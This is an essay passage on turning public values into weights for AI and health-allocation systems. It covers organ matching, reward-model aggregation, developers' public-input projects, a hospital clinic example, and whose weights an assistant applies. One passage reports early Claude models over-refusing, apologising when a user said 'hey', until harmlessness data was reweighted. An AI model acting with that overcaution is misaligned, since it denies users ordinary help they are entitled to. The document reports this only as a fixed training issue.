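Earlier projects asked people about patients or their characteristics. In *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) had people choose between eight patient profiles, which Dickerson and colleagues later used to test language models. Freedman's team turned the choices into a score for each profile. Their program for matching kidney donors with patients first found the largest possible number of transplants, then used the scores only to break ties. The designers themselves had decided to put the number of transplants first, so participants' values could never reduce it.

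The United States now ranks patients waiting for lungs by a weighted sum of characteristics such as medical urgency, expected benefit and distance from the donor. Officials set those weights partly by using an exercise that anyone could join. It asked which of two characteristics, such as blood type and distance, was more important if all else was equal. This is difficult to answer without amounts, since distance may matter more than blood type if it is 1,000 miles but not if it is ten. An open exercise also attracts people who already care about transplants.

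Zilberstein and colleagues object that such questions confuse means with ends. Most people care about distance only because it can lead to damaged hearts and deaths, and they can't be expected to know how a 10 percent weight on distance would affect either. Asking people about outcomes instead leaves that calculation to the computer.

But people asked only about outcomes may not see who would lose. None of the six outcomes refers to age, yet a policy that gains the most life years will tend to favour younger patients. Someone might support more total life years, then object on learning which 65-year-olds would die as a result. Designers could ask about outcomes first, then show participants pairs of patients whose order the new policy would reverse, and let them revise their answers.

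### Does a linear formula fit moral judgement?

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which 20 members of the American public explained how they would choose between kidney patients. Half used thresholds or other rules that a linear formula can't represent. For example, a person might care whether a patient has children to look after but not how many, whereas a linear formula gives the third child as much weight as the first. Some participants ignored most of the patients' characteristics to make the choice manageable. Four of the 20 changed their opinions during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements.

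Twenty interviews can't establish how common these habits are, but they show that one formula may not fit everybody. They also give a reason to care how a system reaches its answer, as well as whether the answer matches what people would choose. A patient who asks why someone else was given priority deserves the actual reason, and a formula that only predicts people's choices may not include it.

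The heart study tested its formula with ten more questions per person. The formula predicted 80 percent of the answers in which the participant had a preference. Three language models that were also given participants' written explanations did no better. Among the 13 people who gave explanations, the formula was right 82 percent of the time and the best language model 79 percent, a difference of about four answers in 130. These results support the linear formula as a practical choice. It still got one answer in five wrong, and the test can't separate people who answered inconsistently from people whose values aren't linear, because none of the ten questions repeated an earlier one.

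A linear formula probably suits national outcomes better than it suits patients, since preventing 100 deaths is plausibly twice as good as preventing 50. Even so, some people may want a minimum transplant rate for disadvantaged groups and care much less about improvements above it. Designers also have a practical reason to accept a linear formula that fits people's values imperfectly. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if those values could take any form in which better outcomes never count against an option, the number of questions needed to find the best result could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

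### How training an assistant combines values

Training a general assistant such as ChatGPT also combines many people's values, though the assistant has no list of six weights. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually train the reward model on everyone's comparisons together, without labels showing who made each one.

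Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that this procedure amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks about more chemotherapy. Answer A recommends comfort care, B sets out both choices, and C recommends more treatment. Sixty percent of raters rank them A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the results are:

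| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, comfort care | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B, both choices | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C, more treatment | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model learns to score B highest, although 60 percent of raters prefer A to B. Without C, which nobody ranks first, A would score highest. A developer can therefore change which values the assistant learns by changing the alternatives that raters see. B may be the better result here, since every rater ranks it first or second. But nobody chose the rule for that reason, and it doesn't account for how strongly raters feel.

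*Distributional Preference Learning* proposes that the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, so developers can see where people disagree. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI tried to record the reasons for disagreement. About 1,000 people in 19 countries rated criteria for good answers to several hundred questions, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. The researchers published the full set, including criteria that contradict one another, and a core set of up to four compatible criteria per question. They acknowledge that the core set often reflects the dominant views among participants.

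When the researchers later asked people to rank new answers, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria only a little over 60 percent of the time. But the scores matched about 75 percent of the crowd's combined ranking, which the researchers calculated by averaging each answer's position, another form of Borda count. A system can therefore match a group much better than it matches the group's members, so a developer who reports only agreement with the combined ranking leaves out much of the disagreement.

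### What developers have done with public input

In 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Software identified two groups with different opinions, and the researchers kept only statements that both groups accepted. They then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on the company's. The two were equally helpful, and the model trained on the public's rules had less social bias on a standard test.

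Including only the statements both groups accept keeps either group from imposing its values on the other, but it leaves out the tradeoffs that most need a weight. One rejected statement put the common good ahead of individual rights, and another put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. A health system has to decide between claims like these even when the groups disagree.

Participants had voted on rules in words, but Anthropic's researchers also had to decide how much avoiding harm should count against being helpful. Their early models gave so much priority to avoiding harm that they apologised when a user said "hey". The researchers fixed this by reducing the weight on the harmlessness data.

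For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the roughly 1,000 people who later provided the CoVal ratings ranked four possible answers to each question. A model that ranked the same answers by the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, agreed with them about 80 percent of the time. That model had learned from data on human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from its training and not from the written rules. OpenAI adopted some proposed changes to the Model Spec and postponed or rejected others. It acknowledges that participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another, so the project did not measure how much of one value people would give up for another, which a health system needs to know.

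Both companies still seek outside views and keep the final decision. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes continued investment in collective alignment, but staff from across the company approve changes. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith were the lead authors of a much longer set of principles that Anthropic published in January 2026, *Claude's Constitution*, with contributions from colleagues and outside reviewers. Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups (*Widening the conversation on frontier AI*). It also interviewed users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for AI (*What 81,000 people want from AI*). These exercises can reveal concerns that staff would have missed, but they don't give the public a vote on any value weight.

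### A procedure drawn from the health evidence

The health surveys and NICE's experience suggest six steps for anyone who wants to put public values into an objective:

1. Ask under a stated budget. Participants in NICE's dialogue became more cautious when they learned that other patients would lose care. Each question should show what the same money, staff or organs would otherwise achieve, and offer only results that a real policy could deliver.
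2. Vary the wording. Researchers should randomly assign people to versions with and without an "equal chance" answer, and with percentages or numbers of people. If a weight changes greatly between versions, the designer shouldn't treat it as a firm public value.
3. Publish the spread of answers. The mean and the median can lead to different decisions, so readers need to see both, along with results for the groups that stand to gain or lose and the number of people who dropped out.
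4. Separate measured values from cost limits. NICE fitted its severity weights to the cost of an older rule, so nobody can read the public's values from them. A system should maximise weighted benefit subject to a budget, with the weights and the budget recorded separately. When money is short, the budget should fall and the weights should stay the same.
5. Name who decides. A survey can inform a decision about weights, but a person or board has to adopt them, give reasons and hear objections.
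6. Set a review date. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and concluded that alignment with human values is an ongoing process, partly because it has to balance the conflicting demands of different groups. NICE is still waiting for the survey meant to test the weights it adopted in 2022.

The procedure is slow and can be expensive, so it may not be worthwhile for a system that only schedules appointments. But without it, the weights come from the designer or the training data.

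### A hospital tool

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to allocate a budget of 100 places a week at a chronic pain clinic. Researchers could ask local people, including patients on the waiting list, to compare results for the whole list, such as the average reduction in pain, the longest wait and the share of places that go to people from poor areas.

The hospital would then run the system on past referrals with the mean weights, the median weights and equal weights. If 88 of the 100 places went to the same patients each time, only the other 12 would depend on the choice of weights. The board could review those cases, choose a set of weights that anti-discrimination law allows and publish its reasons.

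Neither the company that supplies the system nor the engineer who installs it should set the weights. The finance director should not lower the weight on severe pain because severely ill patients take longer to treat. If the clinic can afford only 80 places, the hospital should say so and leave the weights unchanged. It should review the weights after a year and retest the system whenever the supplier updates it, because an updated model may rank patients differently even with the same written weights.

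### An assistant used in many countries

A general assistant doesn't have a single budget or serve a single public. The Netherlands would pay about £67,000 per QALY for patient B in the earlier comparison, and Norway about £27,000. An assistant that averaged the two would use £47,000, a figure that neither country has adopted. Surveying more users wouldn't solve this, and could favour the countries that are easiest to survey. About a third of participants in OpenAI's 2025 project lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English.

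Developers already rank the instructions their models receive by who gives them. OpenAI puts its own rules first, then those of businesses that build products with its models, then those of users. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes a similar order at Anthropic. Neither order gives health authorities a separate place. If a Norwegian hospital builds a tool on one of these models, the model will follow Norway's rules only if the hospital includes them in its instructions or the developer has told the model to follow local rules.

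A better approach is to let the weights depend on whose resources are at stake:

| Task | Whose weights should apply | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| A patient chooses between treatments they can have | The patient's | Explain the options without assuming that longer life matters most |
| An official allocates a shared budget | The authority responsible for that budget | Apply its published weights and name them |
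| Someone asks what a fair weight would be | No single set | Give the result under several weights and explain the disagreement |

The assistant would then use the Dutch limits for a Dutch official and the Norwegian limits for a Norwegian official. A user could ask what would happen with equal weights, but couldn't make the assistant apply them to an official decision. If a patient is appealing against a refusal, though, the assistant can help them make the strongest honest case, as a lawyer would, without misrepresenting the authority's rule.

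The hardest conflict arises when a public authority's weights seem unjust. Suppose a government told hospitals to count health gains for disabled people at half the normal rate. A developer that complied would help carry out discrimination, but one that refused would be overruling a public authority without having been elected. Refusal is easier to defend if the developer has already published, before any government asks, a short list of weights it will never apply, such as lower weights based on disability or race. Refusal is much harder to defend in ordinary disagreements, such as whether to measure severity by the amount or the share of health lost. A developer in California has no better claim to settle those than the Dutch or Norwegian authorities, and should follow the local rule even if its own survey supports a different one.
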